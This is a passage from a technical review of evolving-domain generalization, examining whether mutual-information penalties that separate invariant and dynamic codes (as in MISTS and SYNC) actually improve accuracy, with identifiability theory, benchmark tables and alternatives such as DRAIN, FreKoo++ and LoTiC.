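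Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-separated models without labels.

MISTS and SYNC train on data with labels and domains, which the theorem leaves out. If the mean of t drifts from 0 to 2, the fixed prior for z_c adds a penalty of 1 nat per photograph for storing (c + t)/√2, which discourages this particular mixture.

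An encoder can mix the invariant and dynamic features in z_c even when I(z_c;z_t) and I(z_c;D) are both zero. Let c be a vector in the plane whose two coordinates are independent standard normals, and let t be an angle that drifts between domains. The encoder stores t in z_t and stores c rotated by t in z_c. Because c is equally likely to point in any direction, the rotated vector has the same distribution for every t. Both mutual information terms are therefore zero, and z_c and z_t together still determine c and t.

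Now suppose the label records whether the original arrow points left or right. The turned arrow usually gives the correct label in a domain where t is close to 0°, but the wrong one in a domain where t is close to 180°. A classifier that uses z_c alone would fail in the second domain, even though z_c passes both tests of independence. A penalty on I(y;D|z_c) would detect the problem. A classifier that receives both codes could also learn to undo the turn, but only for angles similar to those in the training data.

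### Codes with little or nothing in them

Low mutual information between z_c and z_t does not prove that the features have been separated, because a constant code has zero mutual information with every variable. If z_c is constant, I(z_c;z_t) is zero even when z_t contains both the invariant and the dynamic features. Both codes can also end up carrying no information, which C-DSVAE's information terms are meant to prevent. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* attributes this failure to flexible decoders, which can model the data without using the codes. A low value therefore supports separation only alongside evidence that each code carries information, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on that code alone.

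Noise can also hide a dependence. The overlap penalty usually applies to codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, not to their means. Suppose z_c and z_t have the same mean for every photograph, this mean has variance 0.1 across photographs, and each code adds independent noise with variance 0.9. The sampled codes then have a correlation of only 0.1 and mutual information of 0.005 nats, but a classifier that uses the means, as is common, would receive the same information twice.

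Locatello and colleagues observed a similar discrepancy in practice. As they increased regularization, the dependence among sampled coordinates generally fell, but the dependence among the means generally rose. The exception was a method that directly penalizes the covariance of the means. Measurements of separation should therefore use the version of the code, sampled or mean, that the classifier receives.

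### When both features predict the label

Zero mutual information can also be the wrong target. Suppose a binary label is evenly balanced, an invariant feature matches it 90% of the time, a dynamic feature matches it 80% of the time, and the two features are independent given the label. Their conditional mutual information given the label is then zero. But they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so their mutual information is one bit minus the entropy of a 74/26 split, or 0.17 bits.

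This overlap of 0.17 bits comes entirely from the label. If each code depends only on its own feature, the encoder can remove the overlap only by making one of the codes useless for predicting the label. To see why, compare the joint distribution of the two codes with the product of their separate distributions. For a balanced binary label, the difference is

¼ [p(z_c|y=1) − p(z_c|y=0)] · [p(z_t|y=1) − p(z_t|y=0)]

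If the codes are independent, this product is zero for every pair of values, so at least one code must have the same distribution in both classes.

An encoder that combines the features can also keep the invariant feature in z_c and use z_t to record whether the two features agree. The features agree 74% of the time whatever the value of z_c, so z_c and z_t are independent, but together they determine both features. The table compares these options, with all quantities in bits.

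| What the codes store | I(z_c;z_t) | I(z_c;z_t\|y) | Label information in both codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature in its own code | 0.17 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Invariant feature in z_c, noise in z_t | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Invariant feature in z_c, agreement in z_t | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Invariant feature in both codes | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A strong penalty on I(z_c;z_t) rules out the correct separation. Among the remaining codes, the label loss favours the mixture if the classifier can use it. A linear classifier can't, because agreement between the features helps predict the label only in combination with z_c. A linear classifier would therefore lose the 0.11 bits that the dynamic feature adds. Its accuracy would stay at 90%, since the invariant feature always outweighs the dynamic one here, but its probabilities would be less informative. With both features, a classifier can be 97% confident when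 they agree and 69% when they disagree, instead of 90% every time.

A penalty on I(z_c;z_t|y) allows the correct separation and discourages both the mixture and the copy. The label loss then favours the correct separation over the version with noise.

But conditioning on the label is not always right. With the two coins from earlier, a conditional penalty would remove the relation that makes them useful. The penalty fits the Gaussian model behind MISTS but not SYNC's causal graph, and SYNC is designed to maximise the conditional term for causal features. Neither a conditional nor an unconditional penalty prevents the encoder from mixing details unrelated to the label.

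### Experiments with correlated attributes

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, compared the two penalties on data with labelled attributes. Their encoder represents each attribute in a separate part of the code. They trained it with a supervised loss alone, with an added penalty on the mutual information between the parts, and with an added penalty on that mutual information conditional on each attribute in turn.

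If two attributes s₁ and s₂ share information, making their codes independent leaves at least one code unable to determine its attribute. If each code determined its own attribute, the codes would share at least as much information as the attributes do.

Their simplest test is a regression with noisy measurements of two attributes that have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data. Ordinary regression estimates each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other measurement. Using the correlation helps in training, where the model explains 91.9% of the variance, but it explains only 87.6% on the test data. Forcing the codes to be independent gives weights of 1.07 and −0.46, and the model explains only 69.8% in training and 65.0% on the test data. The conditional version uses only the attribute's own measurement and explains 90.9% in both.

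Funke and colleagues ran a more realistic test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender and smiling as the attributes. They selected training pictures so that the two attributes had a correlation of 0.8, with most men smiling and most women not. The table gives the error rates on validation pictures with the same correlation.

| Group | Ordinary loss | With penalty on mutual information | With conditional penalty |
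|---|---|---|---|
| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Both penalties reduce errors in the rare groups. But the unconditional penalty makes errors in the common groups five to six times as frequent, while the conditional penalty roughly doubles them. With all four groups weighted equally, the average error is 22.8% with the ordinary loss, 22.3% with the unconditional penalty and 15.5% with the conditional one.

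To estimate the conditional penalty, Funke and colleagues train a discriminator on true and shuffled codes, shuffling only among examples with the same value of one attribute. This requires discrete attributes and at least some attribute labels, although the conditional version still did best with fewer labels. Evolving-domain datasets normally label only y, so conditioning can remove the dependence that comes from y but not dependence from other causes.

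Funke and colleagues avoided variational autoencoders because the ELBO encourages independence between all the coordinates of the code. MISTS and SYNC face the same difficulty, since the ELBO would still discourage overlap even if a conditional penalty replaced their explicit one.

### When the invariant part influences the dynamic part

Dynamic features can also depend directly on static ones. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* gives the example of rotating shapes. A square looks the same after a quarter turn but a heart doesn't, so the range of distinguishable angles depends on the shape. Static features can't depend on dynamic ones, because they would then change too.

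The paper therefore separates the static factor s from the noise ε that drives the movement, rather than from the movement itself. The noise is independent of s even when the movement depends on it. A static encoder estimates s from each frame, and an invertible network then turns the frames into a dynamic code, given s. During training, the method shuffles the static estimates among the frames of a clip and reconstructs each frame with an estimate from another frame, so keeping information specific to one moment in the static code does not help reconstruction.

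The paper compares the new method with C-DSVAE by repeating the earlier recognition test, with a fixed static code and new movements. On moving shapes with independent factors, C-DSVAE preserved the shape 98.2% of the time and the new method 99.0%. When the shapes also rotated and bounced according to their size, C-DSVAE fell to 74.3% while the new method stayed at 99.0%. On videos of a robot arm whose movement depended on the object and the lighting, C-DSVAE preserved the object's shape 43.8% of the time and the new method 90.2%.

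The independence penalty may not account for all of these differences. The new method also has a more flexible network and a pretrained autoencoder, and C-DSVAE draws new movements from a prior that ignores the object. But the two methods performed almost equally on the independent shapes, which suggests that dependence between the factors caused much of the gap.

The paper also claims to prove that its method recovers s and ε separately, each up to an invertible transformation. The arrow example casts doubt on the claim about ε. If ε is a two-dimensional standard normal, the network could rotate it by an angle that depends on s. The resulting dynamic code would still be standard normal and independent of s, and the transformation would still be invertible, so the training loss would be the same. But the code would no longer be a function of ε alone.

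### What does identify the split?

A feature is identifiable if every model that fits the data's distribution exactly recovers it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the coordinates. Several theorems give conditions for identifiability, and each uses information beyond the independence of the codes.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses an additional observed variable u, such as a time period or class label. It assumes that the coordinates of z are independent given u and follow exponential-family distributions, such as the Gaussian, and that different codes never produce the same noise-free input. The distributions must also vary enough with u. For n Gaussian coordinates whose means and variances both change, this requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different values of u. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions,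 the model recovers the coordinates up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. In a simulation with five coordinates and 40 time segments, the average correlation between true and recovered coordinates was above 0.95, while three ordinary variational autoencoders failed to recover them.

The number of domains required is a serious restriction. The 19 training periods of Portraits would allow at most nine coordinates, but SYNC's two codes have 64 coordinates in total on most datasets, which would require 129 periods. The condition also fails for a feature that never changes with u, so the theorem doesn't show that an invariant z_c can be identified from time alone.

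Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that if the coordinates are Gaussian and only their means change, some linear mixing always remains. This applies to the dynamic part of the Gaussian model behind MISTS, where μ_t moves while σ_t stays fixed. If the means drift in enough directions, a fixed prior for z_c could still rule out linear mixtures of invariant and dynamic features. But the coordinates of z_t could remain mixed with one another, which is a problem for a method like SYNC that selects whole coordinates as causal.

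Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, allow part of the code to be invariant. They again assume that all coordinates are independent within a domain, with smooth, positive densities and an invertible map from codes to inputs. Their first theorem shows that 2n_s + 1 sufficiently different domains are enough to recover each of n_s changing coordinates, up to order and an invertible transformation. Nineteen periods could then be enough to identify nine dynamic coordinates, however large the invariant part is.

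Their second theorem is that the invariant part can be recovered as a block, with no dynamic information in it. It also requires any set of codes not defined by z_c alone to have different probabilities in at least two domains. As written, this condition seems impossible to satisfy. If c is a standard normal coordinate of the invariant part and t is a dynamic coordinate, the event that c and t have the same sign has probability ½ in every domain, however t is distributed. The turned arrow satisfies the other assumptions but mixes t into z_c, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow without this condition.

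Trained networks may still avoid such solutions. Kong and colleagues simulated data with two invariant and two changing coordinates. With three, five, seven and nine domains, the correlation for the changing coordinates was 0.67, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.91, respectively, and the R² for the invariant part was 0.59, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.85. The first theorem requires at least five domains here, but recovery was clearly better with seven or nine.

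The theorem is also hard to apply to Portraits. In Kong and colleagues' model, the features produce the label, so the features can be independent within a domain. If gender, the label in Portraits, instead influences both face and fashion, the features depend on each other through it. Treating each class separately during training could restore independence.

The order of the data can also provide information. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, study hidden factors that depend on their own earlier values. According to the summary in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), their model recovers each factor up to order and an invertible transformation if the past influences the factors in sufficiently different ways. This condition requires certain gradients of the factors' transition probabilities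 to be linearly independent. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) adds that the causal relations over time are then also identifiable if there are no hidden common causes.

Time order alone is not enough to separate the factors. Suppose two factors each equal 0.9 times their previous value plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. Rotating the pair gives two new factors that follow exactly the same rule, so we can't recover the original factors from the data. The result also concerns sequences in which one state leads to the next, so it would suit a fixed traffic camera better than Portraits, where consecutive photographs show unrelated students.

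von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, use pairs of inputs that share their invariant content but may differ in style. They allow content to influence style, and they don't require any of the factors to be independent. The main assumptions are a smooth, invertible map from factors to inputs, content that is exactly the same within each pair, and style factors that each change in at least some pairs. Under these conditions, a model that gives both inputs the same code while preserving as much information as possible recovers the content as a block, up to an invertible transformation. The theorem doesn't recover the style factors.

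Pairs of inputs with the same c but different t rule out the turned arrow, because it would give the two inputs different codes. The altered clips in C-DSVAE are roughly such pairs, but Portraits and Caltran have no suitable ones. Portraits has no photos of the same student in different decades, and in Caltran the theorem would identify the shared road layout rather than the vehicles.

All of these guarantees assume that the distributions are known exactly. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the results based on auxiliary variables hold only as the sample size tends to infinity, so practitioners have no guidance on how much data they need. A dataset could therefore have enough periods to satisfy a theorem but too few photographs in each period to recover the features.

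## Does cleaner separation improve accuracy on future data?

On average, MISTS and SYNC are more accurate on later domains than LSSAE and ordinary training. But the published experiments don't show that separation is the reason, because both methods also change other parts of the model. The most direct evidence is from rotated digits, where adding information terms raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points in each paper, which is close to how much accuracy might vary between training runs.

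### The benchmarks

Both papers follow the setup of Qin and colleagues, training on the first half of the domains, choosing settings on the next sixth, and testing on the last third.

| Dataset | Training / validation / test domains | Task | What orders the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 15 / 5 / 10 | Classify points in the plane | Position of the points |
| Sine | 12 / 4 / 8 | Classify points around a sine curve | Position along the curve |
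| Rotated MNIST | 10 / 3 / 6 | Recognise ten digits | Angle, from 0° to 180° |
| Portraits | 19 / 5 / 10 | Classify gender | Year |
| Caltran | 19 / 5 / 10 | Detect vehicles | Time of recording |
| Power supply | 15 / 5 / 10 | Classify hourly electricity records | Day |
| Online news | 12 / 4 / 8 | Predict how widely readers share articles | Month |

Xie and colleagues use Sine-C, the version of Sine with the abrupt label reversal, instead of online news. Seven of its twelve training domains already follow the reversed rule, so a method only has to stop applying the old rule and doesn't need to forecast the reversal.

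The rotated digits are much harder here than in ordinary domain generalization. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy for ordinary training on six angles from 0° to 75°, where each angle in turn serves as the test domain. Most of those tests only require interpolation. In the evolving version, training stops at 90° and the test angles run from 130° to 180°. Ordinary training then reaches 43.6% in the experiments of He and colleagues. (Their description mentions steps of 15°, but that would give 13 domains instead of 19, and their detailed results use steps of 10°.)

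Accuracy barely differs between methods on some of the other datasets. On power supply, for example, all 21 methods in the SYNC comparison score between 70.7% and 71.7%.

A good average accuracy on Caltran is weak evidence that a model recognises vehicles. Two weak baselines, MMD and AndMask, have almost identical accuracies in every test period, ranging from about 30% to 94%. This suggests that both give the same answer for nearly every picture, in which case their accuracies show how often that answer is correct in each period. It is correct more than 90% of the time in every third period, presumably at night when there are few vehicles. A rule that always predicted the period's more common class would average about 70.3%. LSSAE also averages 70.3% and SYNC 72.2%, and SYNC is less accurate than this rule would be in six of the ten test periods. The rule requires knowing the more common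 class in advance, but the adaptive part of a model could learn to forecast it from a daily cycle.

### What MISTS and SYNC achieve

The table shows average percent accuracy across all test domains. The first three columns of results come from Xie and colleagues and the last three from He and colleagues.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LSSAE | MISTS | Ordinary training | LSSAE | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
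| Circle | 49.3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 49.9 | 73.8 | 84.7 |
| Sine | 62.7 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 76.1 |
| Sine-C | 62.3 | 63.6 | 70.1 | – | – | – |
| Rotated MNIST | 41.6 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Portraits | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| Caltran | 61.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Power supply | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Online news | – | – | – | 65.9 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
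| Average | 62.3 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 73.1 |

MISTS beats LSSAE by 9.8 points on Sine and 6.5 on Sine-C. These two datasets account for about four fifths of its total advantage. On the other five datasets, the difference ranges from −0.8 to +2.2 points and averages 0.7. Xie and colleagues also report accuracy on the first test domain alone, where MISTS averages 77.9% and LSSAE 73.3%. Without the two Sine datasets, that gap also falls to 0.7 points.

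Better separation may not explain the gains on Sine, because MISTS also gives its classifier the dynamic code z_t, which LSSAE does not. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSSAE performs poorly on Sine because its classifier is built on invariant features. The training domains cover the left half of the curve and the test domains lie further right, so a point's horizontal position is a dynamic feature, and a classifier needs it to determine the curve's height at that point. Giving the classifier z_t could therefore help on Sine even if z_t overlapped with the invariant code z_c.

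SYNC averages 73.1% accuracy, 3.4 points above LSSAE and 9.2 above ordinary training. He and colleagues also report accuracy in the worst test domain of each dataset, which averages 63.4% for SYNC, 56.2% for LSSAE and 51.9% for ordinary training. Circle and Sine again account for most of SYNC's advantage over LSSAE on both measures. On online news, ordinary training has a slightly higher average than SYNC.

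He and colleagues cite MISTS but leave it out of their comparison. The two papers' scores can't replace a direct test, because LSSAE scores 63.5% on Circle in one paper and 73.8% in the other. This 10.3-point difference for the same method is larger than the gap between MISTS and LSSAE on any dataset in the table.

SYNC's advantage grows with distance from the training data. On rotated digits, it leads LSSAE by about one point at 130° and 140°, and by five to seven points from 150° onwards. On Circle, LSSAE is more accurate in the first four test domains but then drops to about 50%, while SYNC stays at 80% or above in all but one domain. Portraits is hardest in its first test period, roughly the early 1980s, when ordinary training reaches 75.5% and SYNC reaches 81.0%. By the early 1990s, both are above 93%.

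### The missing variant of MISTS

Xie and colleagues removed parts of MISTS one at a time and tested the resulting variants on rotated digits. The table arranges the variants by what the classifier receives and includes standard deviations.

| What the classifier uses | With information terms | Without information terms |
|---|---|---|
| z_c, z_t and w_t | 47.5 ± 1.3 | Not tested |
| z_c and w_t | 45.7 ± 1.1 | 44.3 ± 1.4 |
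| z_t and w_t | 10.2 ± 0.2 | 11.4 ± 0.4 |
| z_c and z_t | 42.1 ± 1.3 | Not tested |

The decisive comparison would be between full MISTS and the same model without its information terms, but results for the latter are missing. Xie and colleagues rely on the second row, where they call the drop from 45.7% to 44.3% significant and conclude that clean separation is crucial. But the drop is about one standard deviation, and they don't say how many runs each figure is based on. With three runs per variant, the drop would be about 1.4 times its standard error, and it would take about seven to reach the common threshold of twice the standard error.

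Even if the 1.4-point effect is real, it may not carry over to the full model, whose classifier can still use invariant information that has leaked into z_t.

The third row provides little evidence of leakage. Accuracy is slightly higher without the information terms, and Xie and colleagues suggest that z_t then contains some invariant information. But 11.4% is about what a classifier would score by always answering "1", the most common digit in MNIST. The dynamic code therefore seems to contain almost no digit information that a linear classifier can use, with or without the information terms.

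The adaptive classifier has a larger measured effect. Without w_t, accuracy falls by 5.4 points to 42.1%, close to the 41.6% that ordinary training achieves. Adding z_t to z_c raises accuracy by another 1.8 points.

### Adding the separation penalty to SYNC

He and colleagues include the comparison missing for MISTS, at least for a simpler version of SYNC. They start with the sequential autoencoder and its label losses, then add the other terms, again using rotated digits.

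| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and label losses | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| With separation penalty | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| With separation penalty and static contrastive loss | 48.7 | 44.1 |
| With separation penalty and dynamic contrastive loss | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Full SYNC | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The separation penalty adds 1.6 points to the average, but the result is below the 46.4% that LSSAE reaches in the same paper without such a penalty. The two contrastive losses together add another 5.1 points. They group pictures by class, so their benefit needn't come from separating static features from dynamic ones. He and colleagues don't test the contrastive losses without the separation penalty, so it's unclear whether full SYNC needs the penalty.

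It is also hard to judge how reliable the 1.6-point difference is. If 70,000 digits are spread over 19 domains, each domain has about 3,700, and sampling alone gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 0.8 points. The margins that He and colleagues give for the baselines are between 0.6 and 0.9 points at every angle, so they probably reflect the size of the test set and don't include differences between training runs. If SYNC's accuracy varies between runs as much as MISTS's does, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

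The penalty is also very weak on this dataset. Its weight is 0.005 and the estimate it multiplies has a usable range of ln 48, or 3.9 nats, so the penalty can change the training loss by only about 0.02 nats per picture. By comparison, guessing randomly among ten digits gives a label loss of 2.3 nats. A term this small could still matter if nothing else in the objective opposes it, but a new random seed might change accuracy just as much, which is worth checking.

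SYNC's weight on the penalty varies by a factor of 1,000 across datasets:

| Dataset | Weight on the penalty | SYNC's gain over LSSAE | LSSAE's gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 10.9 | 23.9 |
| Sine | 1 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Portraits | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.005 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Caltran | 0.005 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Power supply | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Online news | 0.001 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

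SYNC's accuracy gain over LSSAE is largest on Circle and Sine, where its mutual-information penalty is strongest, as expected if separation helps. But LSSAE has no such penalty, and its gain over ordinary training is also largest on these two datasets. Both gains may be large just because any method that models change well does well on simple synthetic data.

Results on three further versions of Circle don't establish whether cleaner separation improves accuracy. SYNC beats LSSAE by 14.1 points when the boundary between the classes moves gradually, 8.9 points when it jumps, and 23.2 points when it fluctuates irregularly. The lead is largest for the irregular boundary, which has the least predictable pattern to separate and forecast.

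### Why separation might help

A classifier that receives both codes doesn't necessarily need them to be separate. In the earlier Gaussian example, an invariant feature c and a dynamic feature t both have variance 1, and the log-odds of the label are 2c + 2mt, where m drifts over time. If the encoder instead stores the mixtures (c + t)/√2 and (c − t)/√2, the correct weights on them are √2(1 + m) and √2(1 − m). If m follows a straight line over time, so do both of these weights. If the past weights were known exactly, a linear forecast would be equally accurate for either pair of codes.

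Separation helps when the past weights are uncertain, because it lets a model treat the weight on c as constant and average its estimates over time. Suppose each of ten training domains gives an independent estimate of this weight with the same error variance. Their average has one tenth of that variance. Extrapolating a fitted straight line to the 14th domain (130° in rotated MNIST) gives about ten times the variance of the average, and extrapolating to the 19th (180°) gives about 23 times. The benefit of knowing which features are invariant should therefore grow with distance from the training data, as SYNC's advantage does.

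But the MISTS objective doesn't require the classifier's weights on z_c to stay constant, and forecasting all the weights freely after separating the codes would lose much of this benefit. The calculation also assumes a linear mixture and a linear forecast. A nonlinear mixture could make the drift harder for a recurrent network to learn.

### How to measure separation

Accuracy alone can't show whether a method separated the features. He et al. therefore also compare the minibatch estimate of mutual information, which falls faster and more steadily in SYNC than in LSSAE. But SYNC, unlike LSSAE, is trained to minimise this estimate, so it should score well even without removing the dependence, for example by making its codes less precise.

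A better measure compares the codes with known factors. One standard score for single coordinates is the mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in their paper on total correlation. An adaptation to two blocks, for an invariant factor s, would be

gap = [I(z_c;s) − I(z_t;s)] / H(s)

A gap of 1 means that z_c determines s and z_t contains no information about it. The gap is zero if both codes contain the same amount of information about s, so it would reveal the equal mixtures described above, even though they are independent of each other.

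The gap is misleading when the factors are correlated. In the earlier example of two balanced binary features that agree 74% of the time, storing each feature in its own code gives a gap of only 0.83, because the dynamic feature contains 0.17 bits about the invariant one. Funke and colleagues point out that most measures in the literature assume uncorrelated attributes, and they propose measuring separation by predictive performance after the correlation changes. One could train a small classifier to predict each factor from its code on data where the factors are correlated, then test it on data where they are not. A classifier that relied on the other factor would lose accuracy.

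Portraits has no labels for factors such as hairstyle or expression, so neither measure applies directly. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) partly addresses this. It learns a separated representation from synthetic data with labelled factors, then transfers it to a different dataset and examines how well the separation is preserved. For rotated digits, both the angle and the digit are known, but Xie and colleagues test whether z_t alone predicts the digit and not whether z_c contains information about the angle.

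### Evidence from other studies of disentanglement

Research on disentangled representations addresses a broader version of the same question. Researchers usually try to give each factor, such as shape, size or colour, its own part of the code. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues built a dataset of a million simulated images and more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the same physical setup. They found that disentanglement was a good predictor of how well a representation worked for tasks outside the training distribution. However, this is a correlation across models, and something else about the better models could have improved both their disentanglement and their performance on those tasks.

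The same study distinguishes cases where only the downstream predictor receives unfamiliar data from cases where the encoder does too. Evolving domains belong to the second group, which is harder. An encoder trained on digits rotated by up to 90° has to process digits rotated by 180°, and no penalty on the training domains can guarantee that z_c stays invariant at that angle.

Several studies report less favourable results for compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar features, such as a shape and a colour that each appeared in training but never together. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), Montero and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that disentanglement in methods based on variational autoencoders was unrelated, or even inversely related, to compositional generalization. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*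 (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear, citing a 2024 result by Montero and colleagues that highly disentangled models can fail on new combinations when the factors interact.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether classifiers could identify the shape and size of objects in new combinations. With features from β-VAE, a variational autoencoder designed for disentanglement, a nonlinear classifier got both right in 14.75% of cases on one synthetic dataset of 3D shapes, 2.34% on another called MPI3D, and none on dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes. All the models performed essentially at chance on MPI3D and dSprites.

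These tests differ from evolving domains, where a model can learn a trend from the order of the data. But they are easier in one way, because the model has already seen every feature value, whereas a digit rotated to 180° has an angle it has never seen. If separated codes often fail to help with new combinations of familiar values, there is little reason to assume they will help with unfamiliar values.

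Separation may also be harder to achieve on realistic data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models on data with correlated factors and found that existing methods failed to disentangle them. According to its theoretical analysis, models that match the distribution of correlated data are not disentangled. A few labels were enough to realign the codes after training. This suggests that labelling the angle or hairstyle in a few pictures might improve separation more than a better estimate of mutual information.

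### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A suitable dataset needs known invariant and dynamic features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) constructs one that would need only small changes. Each domain has its own rotation angle and its own correlation between colour and a binary label. Digit shape predicts the label equally well in every domain, with 25% random label noise. To turn this into an evolving benchmark, one could increase the angle by a fixed amount from one domain to the next and steadily weaken the colour correlation. Shape would then be the invariant feature, colour a dynamic feature that is evidence for the label, and angle a dynamic feature that only provides context.

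The experiment would train four versions of one model, in which the classifier always receives z_c, z_t and w_t:

- **No penalty.** This is the variant missing from the MISTS study.
- **Penalty on I(z_c;z_t).** A higher accuracy than without the penalty would show that the term helps, though not why.
- **Penalty on shuffled pairs.** Here the penalty compares each z_c with the z_t of a different picture. It still discourages overly precise codes, but has no information about how much the two codes of one picture overlap. If it helps just as much, the benefit comes from general regularization.
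- **Supervised separation.** The model receives the true angle and colour during training and learns to store them only in z_t. If even this version is no more accurate than the first, better estimators of mutual information are unlikely to help.

The number of runs matters because the expected effect is small. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the full MISTS model, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference at the 5% significance level requires about 12 runs of each version. The penalty weight should be tuned on the validation domains, separately for each version that uses a penalty.

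Varying that weight would provide a further check. If separation is what improves accuracy, the settings that best separate shape from colour and angle, as measured by classifiers trained on each code, should also be the most accurate on later domains. The improvement should be larger in the last test domain than in the first, because knowing which weights to hold constant helps most there.

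## How well do methods without a mutual-information penalty do?

Several methods for evolving domains improve on ordinary training without penalizing I(z_c;z_t), and some need much less compute than a sequential autoencoder. It is unclear whether they outperform MISTS or SYNC, because the experiments on the newest of these methods don't include either one.

### Forecasting features or weights

SDE-EDG, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an exception, since it has results on the same data as SYNC. It learns continuous paths of features using a stochastic differential equation, which has the general form

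dz = f(z,t) dt + g(z,t) dξ

Here f is the predictable drift, ξ is random noise, and g sets the noise's strength. Such an equation can describe both stable and changing features, since a stable feature has no drift. In the comparison by He and colleagues, SDE-EDG reportedly averages 52.6% on rotated digits, against 50.8% for SYNC, but 71.9% over all seven datasets, against 73.1% for SYNC. The lead on rotated digits is no larger than the variation one might expect between two training runs. The methods also differ in much more than the penalty, so these figures are weak evidence of what the penalty contributes.

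DRAIN, which Bai, Ling and Zhao introduced in 2023, forecasts a network's weights. An LSTM generates weights for each training domain, then continues the sequence to generate weights for later domains. MISTS does something similar with w_t, but only for the final classifier. DRAIN forecasts every weight, so it loses the benefit of holding some constant.

DRAIN also depends on evenly spaced domains. In the *FreKoo++* experiments, DRAIN classified 92.5% of rotated digits correctly when the domains were evenly spaced, compared with 81.4% for one model trained on all past data. When the domains were irregularly spaced, DRAIN fell to 40.9%, while the single model reached 93.4%. Giving DRAIN the time between domains raised its accuracy only to 42.8%.

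The FreKoo++ method avoids fixed steps by describing the weights as a continuous function of time. A network first compresses the weights for each past domain into a short vector h(t). The method then fits this vector with a sum of K modes:

h(t) = Σ_k e^{σ_k t} [a_k cos(ω_k t) − b_k sin(ω_k t)]

The frequency ω_k determines how fast a mode oscillates, and σ_k determines whether it grows or decays. If both are zero, the mode is constant. For each mode, the method learns a weight between 0 and 1 that is high if the mode is slow and persistent. To predict a later date, it extrapolates the persistent part, holds the rest at its last observed value, and decodes the result into network weights.

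This is also a kind of separation, but between predictable behaviour and short-lived fluctuations. A constant feature and a steady trend would both count as predictable. The division seems to matter. On two crescent-shaped clusters of points that rotate over time, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.3% when a hard cutoff replaced the learned weights.

Wild-Time, a 2022 collection of datasets with real changes over time, includes a version of Portraits called Yearbook. On Yearbook, FreKoo++ reached 94.6%, compared with 91.4% for a single model trained on all past data. The best competing method reached 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so it is unclear whether FreKoo++ is better.

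### Separating the fixed and changing parts of an update

Forecasting weights requires many trainable parameters for large pretrained models, even when only a small part of the model changes. A common way to fine-tune such a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) used a LoRA adapter with 225,026 trainable parameters for DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights. Applying DRAIN to this adapter raised the number of trainable parameters to 116 million, and applying the original FreKoo raised it to 697 million, more than ten times the number of weights in DistilBERT.

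Their own method, LoTiC, keeps B and A the same at all dates and puts a small matrix between them:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A,  F_t = exp(tS)

ΔW(t) is the update to one weight matrix at time t, and exp is the matrix exponential. With the usual rank of 8, F_t and S have only 64 entries each, while B and A together have 12,288 for a 768-by-768 attention matrix in DistilBERT. LoTiC therefore adds only 1,152 parameters to the whole DistilBERT adapter.

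LoTiC does not need to identify the "true" fixed and changing parts. Replacing B with BP, S with P⁻¹SP and A with P⁻¹A gives the same update BSA for any invertible matrix P. Mixing the parts this way can harm a classifier that uses only z_c, but LoTiC's predictions stay the same because it always uses the complete product.

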